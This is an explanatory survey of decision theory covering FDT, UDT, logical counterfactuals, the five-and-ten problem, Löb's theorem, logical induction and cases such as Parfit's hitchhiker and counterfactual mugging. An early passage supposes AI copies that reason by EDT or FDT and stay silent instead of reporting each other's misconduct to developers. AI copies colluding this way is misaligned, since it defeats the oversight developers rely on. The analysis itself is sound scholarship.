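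In practice, copies of an AI usually receive different inputs. The FDT formula changes the function's output for one set of observations, but a copy with different observations uses a different output of the same function. Schwarz asks whether the agent should hold those other outputs fixed. If so, FDT may give her no reason to cooperate with a copy that has read a slightly different message. If not, she may choose an action because of the benefits of a different action in a different situation. Yudkowsky and Soares seem to expect the reasoning to extend to similar decisions. In their example, an FDT agent goes to the gym today because next week's decision will be much like this one and she should expect to make it the same way. The question doesn't arise for EDT, which needs only a correlation between the copies' choices. CDT ignores correlations that the agent's act doesn't cause.

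Whether people should want copies to cooperate depends on what the copies are doing. In Schwarz's version of the twins' dilemma, two prisoners each get one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. Developers could create a similar situation by rewarding each copy of an AI for reporting the other's misconduct. Selfish CDT copies would report each other, as the developers want, but EDT and FDT copies would both stay silent, even without communicating.

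## Reasoning about an action the agent can prove it will not take

When an agent that follows functional decision theory (FDT) considers taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, it supposes that its decision function returns an answer that the function doesn't in fact return. Agents that don't follow FDT can face the same difficulty, even without predictors or copies. For example, an agent choosing alone between two banknotes can face it if the agent knows its own program well enough to work out what it will do.

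### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Obviously, it should take the $10. To show how it could fail to, Demski and Garrabrant write the agent and its world as two short programs, each of which can refer to the other's code. In slightly simplified form:

```
Agent A:
  look for a proof, up to some time limit, that
      "if A returns 5, then U returns x, and
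       if A returns 10, then U returns y"
      (x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10)
  if a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5
  otherwise, return 10

Universe U:
  if A returns 10, return 10
  if A returns 5, return 5
```

An agent chooses between $5 and $10 and receives the amount it picks. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 is better, and takes the $10 if it doesn't find one within a time limit. If the time limit is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, even though we would expect the search to fail because the $5 isn't better.

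The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems that are strong enough to reason about their own proofs, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic. If such a system proves that a proof of P would make P true, then it proves P. With □P standing for "P is provable", this is:

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove this statement when P is "0 = 1", so it can't endorse its own methods by proving the statement for every P.

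The proof of the theorem uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P is true". Gödel's techniques let us write such a sentence in arithmetic. Suppose that L is provable. Then the system proves "if L is provable, then P is true". It can also check the proof of L, so it proves that L is provable, and from these two results it proves P. So a proof of L would lead to a proof of P. We assumed that the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", so it can conclude that if L is provable, P is true. This statement is equivalent to L, so the system proves L, and therefore P.

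In the five-and-ten problem, let P be the sentence "if A returns 5, then U returns 5, and if A returns 10, then U returns 0". In formal logic, an "if … then" sentence is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. If the first part is false, the whole sentence counts as true, whatever the second part is. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of it. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent returns 5.
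3. The universe then returns 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent doesn't return 10, so the second half of P is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So a proof of P would make P true. The formal system can prove this for itself, because steps 1 to 4 only trace what the two programs do.
6. By Löb's theorem, the system proves P.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

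P is true, and so is "if A returns 10, then U returns a million", because A never returns 10. The agent hasn't made a logical error, but it wrongly treats a true "if … then" sentence as a forecast of what it would get by taking the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The agent takes the $5 because it can prove that the $10 is worthless, and it can prove this only because it takes the $5. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the proof.

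Demski and Garrabrant admit that the program is slightly rigged, because the agent returns 5 when its search succeeds and 10 when it fails. They also consider an agent that looks for any proof about what each action yields, and then takes the better action. Its choice depends on which proof it finds first. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because it is very easy to show that the universe returns whatever the agent does. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they don't get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If we replace the universe with a more complicated program that pays the same amounts, a spurious proof can bypass the complications that a genuine proof has to work through.

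People don't have this trouble. A person who knows she will take the $10 may struggle to imagine taking the $5, and may conclude something absurd, such as that she would have to be blind. This does no harm, because she still expects to get less money by taking the $5. A formal agent can instead know that it will take the $5 and have an absurd expectation about taking the $10. As long as it acts on that expectation, it never takes the $10, so it never finds out that the expectation is wrong.

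### Conditioning on an action of probability zero

An agent that uses probabilities instead of proofs runs into a different version of the problem. To evaluate taking the $10, it needs the probability of getting $10 given that it takes the $10 bill:

P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10)

If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, both terms on the right are zero, so their ratio is 0/0, which is undefined. Ordinary probability theory makes this hard to avoid because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. That a program returns a particular output on a given input is a logical truth, so an agent that knows its own program and follows the rules of probability perfectly is certain of what it will do.

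Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for evidential decision theory (EDT) excludes actions with probability zero. This avoids dividing by zero, but it leaves an agent that is certain of taking the $5 with no other action to consider. They mention a similar exception in Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends taking one box unless the agent starts out certain that she will take both. In that case she takes both, and her certainty turns out to be justified.

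A real agent arguably should never be certain of its own actions, because even an AI system that knows its source code perfectly can't be sure that its hardware will work. Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why this uncertainty usually doesn't solve the problem. First, if the agent is 95 per cent sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, the spurious proof can still go through within that 95 per cent. Second, although a small amount of uncertainty gives the conditional probability a value, that value may be unreasonable.

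They illustrate the second point with an agent that is confident it will take the left of two paths. It could take the right one only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane, with many other bad consequences. As invented numbers, suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10 to a working agent, while the outcome for a damaged agent is worth −100. The chance of a cosmic ray is one in a million. But given that the agent goes right, a ray must have hit it, so going right has an expected value of −100. The agent therefore always goes left, and so a cosmic ray remains the only thing that could send it right.

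### Random exploration

The agent would have a better estimate of the right path if it sometimes went that way in working order. Suppose it now goes right at random one time in a thousand, in addition to the one time in a million when a ray hits it. The expected value of going right is then

(0.001 × 10 + 0.000001 × −100) / 0.001001 ≈ 9.89

This is close to the true figure of 10, so the agent learns to go right. Demski and Garrabrant call this method epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter that usually stands for a small probability. The agent tries each available action occasionally to find out what happens.

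Exploration works only if the agent can't predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise, the agent could treat exploration as a special case and never apply what it learned to its ordinary decisions. One way to prevent this is a rule that the agent does something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The rule also blocks the spurious proof. If the agent proved that it would take the $5, it would take the $10 instead, so a system that proves only true things can't contain such a proof.

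Exploration also requires the agent to face similar choices many times, so it helps little with a decision that comes up once. Even an agent that has explored for a long time can reach the wrong conclusion about an action, because the action may have different results when the agent takes it at random than when it takes it routinely.

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, in a world where everyone explores in this way. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants someone who wouldn't steal even if they thought they could get away with it. The job pays $50,000, and on rare occasions the agent randomly steals $10,000 worth of goods. The interviewer can't predict these thefts, or may see no point in punishing a one-off anomaly. So in the agent's experience, guards end up with $60,000 if they steal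 and $50,000 if they don't. But if the agent concluded from this that it should steal, the interviewer would notice and it wouldn't get the job.

The same thing happens in Newcomb's problem if the predictor can read the agent's program but can't foresee its random choices. An agent that normally takes only box B finds it full. When it randomly takes both boxes, it gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so it learns to take both. The predictor then starts leaving box B empty. When the agent now randomly takes only box B, it gets nothing instead of $1,000, which confirms that it should take both. Each observation is accurate, yet the agent ends up with $1,000 each time instead of $1,000,000. In effect, exploration has taught it to follow causal decision theory (CDT). A causal theorist would see nothing wrong with that, but exploration can't give an FDT agent the suppositions it needs.

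### Logical uncertainty

An agent can also be unsure of what it will do because it hasn't finished the calculation, even if its hardware is reliable and its choices aren't random. A person can assign a probability of 1/2 to the trillionth digit of pi being even, although the answer follows from the definition of pi. Similarly, an agent that hasn't worked out what its program returns can assign a probability to each possible output. This is called logical uncertainty, and ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for it.

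The best-known theory of logical uncertainty, or uncertainty about mathematical facts, is logical induction, which Garrabrant and others proposed in 2016. It treats an agent's beliefs about mathematics as prices in a betting market. Each mathematical sentence has a price between $0 and $1, and a share pays $1 if the sentence turns out to be provable. The traders are programs with limited computing power. The prices must prevent every such trader from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

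Under this requirement, if a fast program can list an endless series of provable sentences, their prices must eventually rise towards $1. If the market kept pricing them at 80 cents, a trader could buy shares in them, no faster than its earlier bets pay out, and make 20 cents on each one, so its profits would grow without limit. The prices may rise long before anybody has proved the individual sentences, because the trader only needs to recognise the pattern. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability and every provable sentence costs $1.

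These guarantees are about the long run. They put no useful limit on how wrong the price of a given sentence can be on a given day, so an agent facing a single important decision can't rely on them. Garrabrant and his colleagues showed that such a market is possible by giving an algorithm for one, but the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice.

Logical induction has a more basic gap in the five-and-ten problem. Traders can bet on how much the agent will get if it takes the $10, but these bets are cancelled if it takes the $5. If the agent always takes the $5, a trader who knows the right answer never gets paid for it, so nothing corrects the price. Adding random exploration would settle some of the bets, but the agent would then have the security guard's problem. When MacAskill was drafting his critique of FDT, researchers had managed to use logical induction only to define a conditional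 closer to EDT's, which gives the same advice as FDT in some problems but not in general. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent that knows every logical truth can't avoid knowing its own action, but they point out that the problem remains even if the agent doesn't know every logical truth.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more optimistic. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They conclude that FDT's reliance on impossible suppositions is a technical difficulty, not a philosophical one.

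This comparison seems to cover only part of what FDT needs. Nobody knows whether the twin prime conjecture is true, so a mathematician who supposes that it is false may be right. An agent that has already worked out its own action, and then considers acting differently, is supposing something it knows to be false. Mathematicians also do this in proofs by contradiction, but they are trying to derive a contradiction, while an agent that wants to know what would be in the box has to stop before it reaches one.

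### What a logical counterfactual would have to be

A logical counterfactual is a supposition that a mathematical or logical truth is false. Philosophers call a conditional whose "if" part is impossible a "counterpossible".

The usual philosophical account of counterfactuals doesn't work for counterfactuals about a function's output. On that account, "if it had rained, the streets would be wet" is true if the streets are wet in the possible worlds most like ours except that it rained. But there are no possible worlds in which a function returns something other than what it returns, so every conditional that supposes otherwise is true. "If my function returned 'both boxes', box B would be empty" is true, but so is "if my function returned 'both boxes', box B would be full", so an agent can't use either one to make a decision.

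*Cheating Death in Damascus*, another presentation of FDT, calls this the most important new conceptual problem facing the theory. It acknowledges that every known way of fully specifying FDT requires "nontrivial" logical counterfactuals, meaning they aren't all automatically true. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* treats the lack of a theory of counterpossibles as a separate challenge from FDT's counterintuitive advice. Someone who was happy to take one box in every version of Newcomb's problem would still have to explain what the agent is supposing when she considers taking two.

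A simple arithmetic example shows how hard this is. Suppose that 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336. Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe would then both display 7337, which is the kind of conclusion FDT relies on. But subtracting 1048 from both sides gives 6288 = 6289, and subtracting 6288 from both sides of that gives 0 = 1, from which anything follows. To get a useful answer, we have to let the supposition change the two displays but keep the rules of subtraction fixed, or at least not apply them.

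An FDT agent uses a graph of dependencies to decide what would change if it chose differently. In a passage that jessicata later quoted against them, Yudkowsky and Soares call working out this graph from observation and experiment "perhaps the largest open problem" in the study of FDT. They aren't sure that Pearl's methods for causal graphs can be extended to do it. An obvious obstacle is that we can turn on a sprinkler to see whether it makes the pavement wet, but we can't make 6288 + 1048 equal 7337 to see which other facts change.

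Experimenting with a different function would be easier, because different functions really exist. This is the appeal of FDT′, a variant that Yudkowsky and Soares considered and rejected. In FDT′, the agent's actual decision function, d, searches a set of functions that doesn't include d, works out how much she would get if she used each one, and copies the best.

This doesn't help, because the predictor in Newcomb's problem examined an agent running d. To get FDT's answer, the agent still has to suppose that predictors treat d as if it behaved like the function she is considering.

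Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an FDT agent doesn't need a complete theory of impossible suppositions. It only has to answer narrower questions, such as how a particular predictor's forecast would change if the agent's algorithm gave a different output. People do this fairly well when they notice that somebody is anticipating their behaviour, which is some evidence that workable rules of thumb exist, although it doesn't show what they approximate.

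### The argument that there are no such counterfactuals

In the LessWrong post *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, jessicata (2026) argues that the difficulty is philosophical as well as technical. She considers statements about computer programs in a theory such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, which can prove that a program halts on some input and returns a particular answer whenever it does so. A "computational logical counterfactual" is a false supposition about a program's behaviour, for instance that it returns one value when it actually returns another.

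An agent's decision procedure returns some action, so the theory proves that it returns that action. If we add the assumption that it returns a different one, the theory becomes inconsistent and proves every sentence, including both "the box is full" and "the box is empty". The agent therefore can't work out what would happen if it acted differently just by adding that assumption to what is already known.

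In jessicata's view, these logical counterfactuals don't exist and finding them isn't a well-posed problem. FDT needs them, so she concludes that it is ill-defined and that nobody can adequately formalise it. She also defends a weaker claim, that the problem is difficult, impossible or ill-posed, which she thinks the FDT paper already concedes. Her argument covers only the formula that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, not timeless decision theory, updateless decision theory (UDT) or a version of EDT that conditions on logical facts. She had already criticised logical counterfactuals in 2020, and Dai, who proposed UDT, had briefly done so in 2019.

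The inconsistency alone doesn't establish her stronger view. We could accept only some of the conclusions that follow from an impossible supposition, as we do when we draw a graph of dependencies by hand. But then we need a reason to draw the graph one way rather than another. If two people draw different graphs for the same problem and FDT gives them different advice, the theory as it stands doesn't determine which of them is mistaken. A defender of FDT has to show that there is a fact about which graph is correct, and that the agent could discover it. Otherwise, the theory's advice depends partly on a choice made by whoever draws the graph.

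Demski and Garrabrant consider the possibility that there are no correct counterfactuals, and that agents invent them. They don't think this would resolve the confusion, because intelligent agents in the real world still make decisions somehow, and we would still want to know how.

*Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* considers a robot that believes it is free to choose between actions X and Y. The robot has learned that its source code is A, and it takes action X. Later, it simulates A with the same observations and finds, as expected, that A chooses X. To ask what would have happened if the robot had chosen Y, we could suppose that A would have returned Y, which is impossible. Or we could suppose that the robot's source code was not A, which is possible, but the robot has good evidence that it was.

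The second option resembles Schwarz's suggestion that an agent should imagine being a different kind of person. It has the same problem with twins, since a second robot running A might not have changed along with the first.

### Treating FDT as a search over programs

A programmer might think that all this makes a simple matter look mysterious. We can write the environment as a program, Env, that takes the agent's policy as an input and returns how much utility the agent ends up with. The best policy is then the one for which Env returns the highest number:

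best policy = the p that maximises Env(p)

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, Env runs the policy p twice, once for the agent and once for her twin, and then looks up the payoff. It returns $1,000,000 if p cooperates and $1,000 if p defects. In Newcomb's problem, Env runs the policy once to make the prediction, fills box B or leaves it empty, and then runs the policy again to make the choice. With a perfect predictor, a policy of taking one box earns $1,000,000 and a policy of taking both earns $1,000. FDT recommends the policies that earn more, which are cooperating and taking one box. The calculation doesn't involve any impossible suppositions, because the policies are different inputs to Env and it returns a value for each.

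We can represent CDT in the same framework by adding a line to Env that replaces the policy's answer with another action after the predictor has run the policy and filled the boxes. If such an override were possible and the predictor couldn't foresee it, taking both boxes would be the right choice. For example, if a cosmic ray struck an agent's hardware at the last moment and made it take both boxes when its program had chosen one, the agent would get $1,001,000. On this description, CDT and FDT agree about how to maximise but disagree about how an agent can affect its environment. A causal theorist need not accept the description, since she can suppose, as Schwarz does, that the predictor made a mistake.

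Writing the problem as a program makes it much easier to see where an agent's choice enters the world more than once. But it replaces the impossible supposition with a decision about how to write Env. In the twins' dilemma, someone had to decide that the twin's move should come from running p rather than from fixed code. This is easy if the twin runs the same file as the agent. But the twin's program might be in a different language, reach the same decisions by a different method, or be so mixed in with other code that no single part of it corresponds to the agent's policy. The best policy is to defect if we leave the twin's code alone, because Env then treats its move as fixed, and to cooperate if we replace that code with p. Deciding which code to replace, when the same function can appear in many forms, is again the problem of logical counterfactuals.

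The same substitution occurs in Newcomb's problem. An agent searching through the policies is running a search program, which the predictor would examine. Env makes the prediction by running p, which amounts to stipulating that the predictor treats the search program as if it behaved like p. Yudkowsky and Soares said an FDT′ agent would have to suppose this. The stipulation is reasonable if the search ends with the agent carrying out p, but it comes from whoever wrote Env, not from the search.

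Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about decision problems in general. When we study the five-and-ten problem, we describe the universe and try out different agents in it. This requires first dividing the world into an agent and a universe with a hole where the agent goes, which they regard as most of the work. We can do this because we are outside the problem. An agent inside it can't observe how the world would respond to each of its possible actions, because it takes only one of them.

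In the LessWrong parable *How to prove a counterfactual in space pizza court* (transhumanist_atom_understander, 2026), a robot called SophistBot launches pizzas through an asteroid belt and promises to use the shortest route. When a pizza takes an hour to arrive, the customer sues and shows the court a simulation in which the pizza leaves at a different velocity and arrives in 15 minutes. SophistBot objects that this simulation covers only the pizza's flight. It argues that a more realistic one would include the whole pizzeria, with SophistBot and its programming, and that the pizza could then only take the long route. The judge accepts the customer's simulation because everyone in the business plans that way. Another delivery robot later explains that the full simulation is useless for planning anyway, because it only shows a simulated robot starting a simulation, in which another robot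 does the same, until the computer runs out of memory.

The customer's simulation works because it leaves out the robot and treats the launch velocity as a free choice. The same technique makes CDT easier to apply. We can model a physical system as a state and a rule for how the state changes, alter the state by hand, and run the rule forward. The altered history may break a law of physics at the moment of the change, but the calculation is well defined. The technique would be inadequate if the pizza's flight depended on a second robot that ran the same program. Changing the velocity alone would leave out one of the effects that the agent should consider under FDT, while simulating everything would leave no choice to vary.

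Some defenders of FDT have tried to define logical counterfactuals, while others try to do without them. *Operationalizing FDT* attempts to define a logical version of Pearl's "do" operation. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* examines how predictors work instead of using logical counterfactuals or defining when two algorithms are the same. It argues that decision theory starts to turn into game theory whenever predictors forecast what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise.

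A search over programs can handle that kind of forecast without modification because it chooses a complete policy instead of a single action. Env can run the policy on an observation that the agent never makes, and the policy's output can affect how much the agent gets. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses among policies, but they present the simpler version, in which it chooses among actions, because the difference doesn't matter in their examples.

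## Choosing a policy before seeing the evidence

A search over complete policies can pick one that does worse in the situation the agent actually meets, because it does better in other situations that might have come up. An agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) carries out the policy that looked best before it observed anything, even after it learns that it is in a situation where that policy does worse.

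### How the theory works

Dai's 2009 post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, treats the world as a computer program that calls the agent's decision algorithm as a subroutine. The agent doesn't know which program the world is, so it works with a list of candidates and has preferences about how each of them runs. When it receives an input, it estimates how all the programs would run under each output it could return, then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

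The agent never uses the input to change the probabilities of the programs. When it chooses an output for that input, it can ignore any program the output doesn't affect, and this is often enough to reproduce ordinary learning. In one of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, an AI gives a probability that the next ball is red, and it scores more for accurate forecasts. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders of the balls is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red. The AI therefore starts at 1/2 and moves to 4/9 after a red ball, just as it would if it updated its beliefs.

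Dai's first version chose an output only for the input the agent had received, which can leave copies of the agent unable to coordinate. Suppose two copies receive the numbers 1 and 2, each presses button A or button B, and they win $10 each if they press different buttons. A copy that chooses only for its own number has no reason to prefer either button. In February 2010, Dai posted a fix in which the agent chooses a whole policy, such as "A for 1, B for 2", and then carries out its own part. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a policy f as

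EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

Here E is a complete history of how the programs run, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to that history if it follows the policy f. The agent finds the best policy, f*, without looking at its input X, and then returns f*(X).

In the notation used earlier for expected utility, the contrast with updating first is:

Update first: on seeing x, choose the action a that maximises Σ P(o if a; x) · U(o)

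Updateless: choose the policy f that maximises Σ P(o if f) · U(o), and on seeing x, do f(x)

The second rule still lets an agent use evidence, because a policy can specify different actions for different observations. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that judging the choice by the earlier beliefs would mean ordering avocado. Demski replied that the best policy by those beliefs is to order whichever sandwich you turn out to like. The two rules differ only when what the agent would do after an observation affects how likely it is to make that observation, or how well it does after a different one.

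### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99 per cent accuracy whether the agent is lying. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000.

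Once the agent reaches the city, paying no longer gets her anything. A CDT agent keeps the money because paying would have no good effects, and an EDT agent keeps it because paying would only be evidence that she was $1,000 poorer. If they know this about themselves, neither can honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave either one behind.

An updateless agent compares the policies by their expected value back in the desert. If the driver recognises honest promises and lies equally well, the policy of paying is worth 0.99 × −$1,000 + 0.01 × −$1,000,000 = −$10,990. The policy of keeping the money is worth 0.99 × −$1,000,000 = −$990,000. So she pays, even though she is already safe.

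The transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, has the same structure. The agent can see into both boxes. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B only if she predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000 in box A behind after seeing both boxes full.

| Parfit's hitchhiker | Payoff | Transparent Newcomb problem | Payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The driver leaves her | −$1,000,000 | Box B is empty and she takes box A | $1,000 |
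| She reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Box B is full and she takes only box B | $1,000,000 |
| She reaches the city and keeps the money | $0 | Box B is full and she takes both | $1,001,000 |

Each payoff on the right is the payoff on the left plus $1,001,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome does not change what an agent that maximises expected utility will choose. With a 99 per cent accurate predictor, a policy of leaving box A behind when both boxes are full is worth $990,010, and a policy of taking both is worth $11,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as in the desert case.

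FDT gives the same advice as UDT here, because an FDT agent doesn't treat the full box as a fact to hold fixed. She uses what she sees only to identify which output of her decision function to vary.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. They suggest this is because dying in the desert is more vivid than losing a prize, or because cheating someone who saved your life seems immoral, and they put little trust in intuitions that depend on how a problem is presented. But if paying seems right because of gratitude and honesty, the hitchhiker's case doesn't support leaving money in a box when nobody is owed anything.

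### Paying for something that didn't happen

The hitchhiker pays for a rescue that took place, but in counterfactual mugging the agent pays and gets nothing in return. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the problem on 19 March 2009. In Dai's version, an AI has $100, and Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the AI for the $100. On tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid on heads. The coin lands heads, and Omega asks for the money.

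An AI that updates on the result compares the $0 it would have after paying with the $100 it would have after refusing, so it refuses. An updateless AI compares policies. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves it with 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050 on average, and refusing leaves it with $100. Even with a much less accurate predictor, paying is the better policy as long as it raises the AI's chance of getting the prize on tails by more than one percentage point.

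CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega, but *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong, points out that they would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss. *Another attempt to explain UDT* describes the updateless view as giving both results equal weight, even after the agent learns which one occurred.

The high/low card game in Demski and Garrabrant's survey is a less artificial version. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then gives a probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, so she wants p to be as low as possible. Bob loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² dollars if it is high. If he assigns probability h to the card being high, his expected loss is h(1 − p)² + (1 − h)p². This is smallest when p = h, so he should say what he believes. He can't see Alice's face, but he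 is good at working out how she thinks.

| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Show a low card, hide a high one | $0 | $1 | 50¢ |
| Never show the card | 25¢ | 25¢ | 25¢ |

Suppose Alice plays only once and sees a low card. Showing it would cost her nothing, while hiding it would cost her 25 cents. But if she would show a low card, Bob can infer that any card she hides is high. An updateless Alice therefore hides the low card. She gives up 25 cents to save 75 cents in the equally likely case, which didn't happen, where her card is high. Demski and Garrabrant regard the game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging. People do something similar when they refuse to comment on false rumours so that their silence won't confirm the true ones, although they usually expect to face more rumours later.

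### Refusing blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who has information that would cost both her and the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it, and once the program is running, only a $1,000 payment from the agent can stop it. She predicts the agent perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees that the agent will pay. The agent receives a letter saying that the program is running.

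CDT and EDT agents pay because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, which is why the blackmailer chooses them. UDT and FDT agents compare the policies of paying and refusing. Paying costs $1,000, but if their policy is to refuse, the blackmailer never starts the program and they never get the letter, so they refuse.

If the predictor is fallible, a few agents that refuse will get the letter anyway. Suppose the blackmailer mistakenly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of such agents. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, so it is still the better policy, even for an agent holding the letter. With an error rate of 0.11 per cent, refusing would cost $1,100 on average and the agent would pay. It would also pay a blackmailer who threatened everyone, however they were likely to respond. So updateless agents refuse threats only when their refusal makes a threat sufficiently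 unlikely.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz considers someone who could avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay, because the victim is already being blackmailed and so avoiding blackmail isn't an option. Schwarz also finds the calculation strange, since refusing gets its high value from cases in which there is no blackmail to refuse.

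Whether refusing is the better policy depends partly on the size of the demand. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is better only if the blackmailer wrongly targets fewer than one in a million of those who would refuse. If the blackmailer is less reliable, an updateless agent would pay the dollar, as Schwarz recommends. The strange advice to refuse therefore applies in fewer cases, but this doesn't answer Schwarz's objection in the case he describes.

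A commenter on Schwarz's post quoted a defence by the LessWrong user dxu, who argues that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical version of the victim that a predictor is considering. On this view, whether the victim pays determines whether the situation is real. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. As in the twins' dilemma, he would rather change what the agent cares about. A CDT agent too proud to give in would refuse to pay, and blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone.

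### Precommitment and the value of information

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents already accept that the updateless policies are better. If they knew they were about to face the transparent Newcomb problem, both would bind themselves to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that if it is rational to make a commitment, it is also rational to act predictably as if one had made it. Making a real commitment takes foresight and often resources, whereas an agent that acts this way doesn't need to arrange anything in advance.

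Some causal decision theorists, including James Joyce, reject this step and accept that the rational choice can change once the predictor has left. MacAskill's distinction between judging acts and judging agents allows a similar reply about Parfit's hitchhiker.

The second argument is that an EDT agent can expect accurate information about her surroundings to harm her, which Yudkowsky and Soares find alarming. In the ordinary Newcomb problem, she takes one box and expects $990,000. In the transparent version, she takes both boxes and expects $11,000. She would therefore pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold if the predictor took the blindfold into account.

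An updateless agent doesn't have this problem, because she can choose a policy of doing the same thing whatever she sees. Extra information gives her more policies to choose from and takes none away. This guarantee depends on other people responding to what she would do with the information. If they punish her simply for looking, she too may be better off not looking.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a post from July 2026, keeps the recommendations but drops the claim that they come from a theory of rational choice. It describes an agent that pays as cooperating with its past self. This makes paying easier to understand, since people often keep promises that no longer benefit them. But a causal theorist can still ask why the agent should cooperate with a past self whose plan has turned out badly.

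### The Bomb case

MacAskill's main example against acting on an earlier plan involves two open boxes, one of which the agent must take. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Long ago, a predictor simulated the agent. If the simulation took the right box, the predictor put a bomb in the left one, and otherwise the predictor left it empty. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions, and has left a note explaining that she predicted the agent would take the right box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never meet another predictor.

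FDT recommends taking the left box, even though the agent will burn to death. The reason is that when an agent takes the left box, the predictor has almost certainly foreseen it and left out the bomb, which saves her $100. MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what the world is like and what each action would get her should choose the action with the best result. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

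Demski replied that this is like criticising a good bet because it happened to lose. The case specifies the predictor's failure rate, so it also describes the far more common outcome in which an agent who would take the left box finds it empty. He thinks a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge a policy by how well it does across all the outcomes those agents could face. If the agent were told only that one box contains a bomb and the other costs $100, Demski would consider this a different problem, in which an FDT agent would pay.

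A smaller risk makes Demski's comparison more plausible. Suppose the predictor fails once in 100,000 times. Someone who would rather accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of death than pay $100 should, before seeing the boxes, prefer a policy of taking the left box. Many people accept risks of that size to save money or time. But a gambler who has lost can't get her stake back, whereas the agent looking at the bomb can still save her life for $100. The comparison explains why the policy was good to adopt, but leaves open whether the agent should stick to it after seeing the bomb.

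Another commenter asked what the simulated agent sees. If the simulated agent sees an empty left box, she takes it, so a real agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. An updateless agent can then follow the policy "left if it is empty, right if there is a bomb" and survive. The difficulty arises only if the simulated agent also sees a bomb, because then the agent can't tell whether she is simulated or real. If she cares only about herself, she might reason that taking the left box makes no difference to her if she is simulated and kills her if she is real, so she should pay for the right box.

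UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness because its utility function ranks histories of the world and doesn't mark which person in a history is "me". The commenter thought this might be a problem for a theory of human choice, but saw little reason to give an AI such values. Someone replied that even a selfish person would want to commit to the left box before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but said the selfish person could still point out that she hadn't made the commitment.

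### Which beliefs come first

In Schwarz's case Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, and his father probably followed FDT when making the same decision. A commenter objected that the father must have had a similar reason to have children, as must the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor whose own existence didn't depend on such a choice. That ancestor would have avoided the misery of parenthood by having no children, so none of his descendants would exist. Schwarz answered that he never meant the generations to match with certainty. If the father only probably made the same choice, the man can exist and FDT can still recommend that he have children.

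What UDT recommends to the man depends on whether his starting beliefs include the fact that he exists. If they don't, a policy of having children makes his existence more likely. If they do, the policy only makes him miserable. The formula for UDT doesn't determine which starting beliefs are correct.

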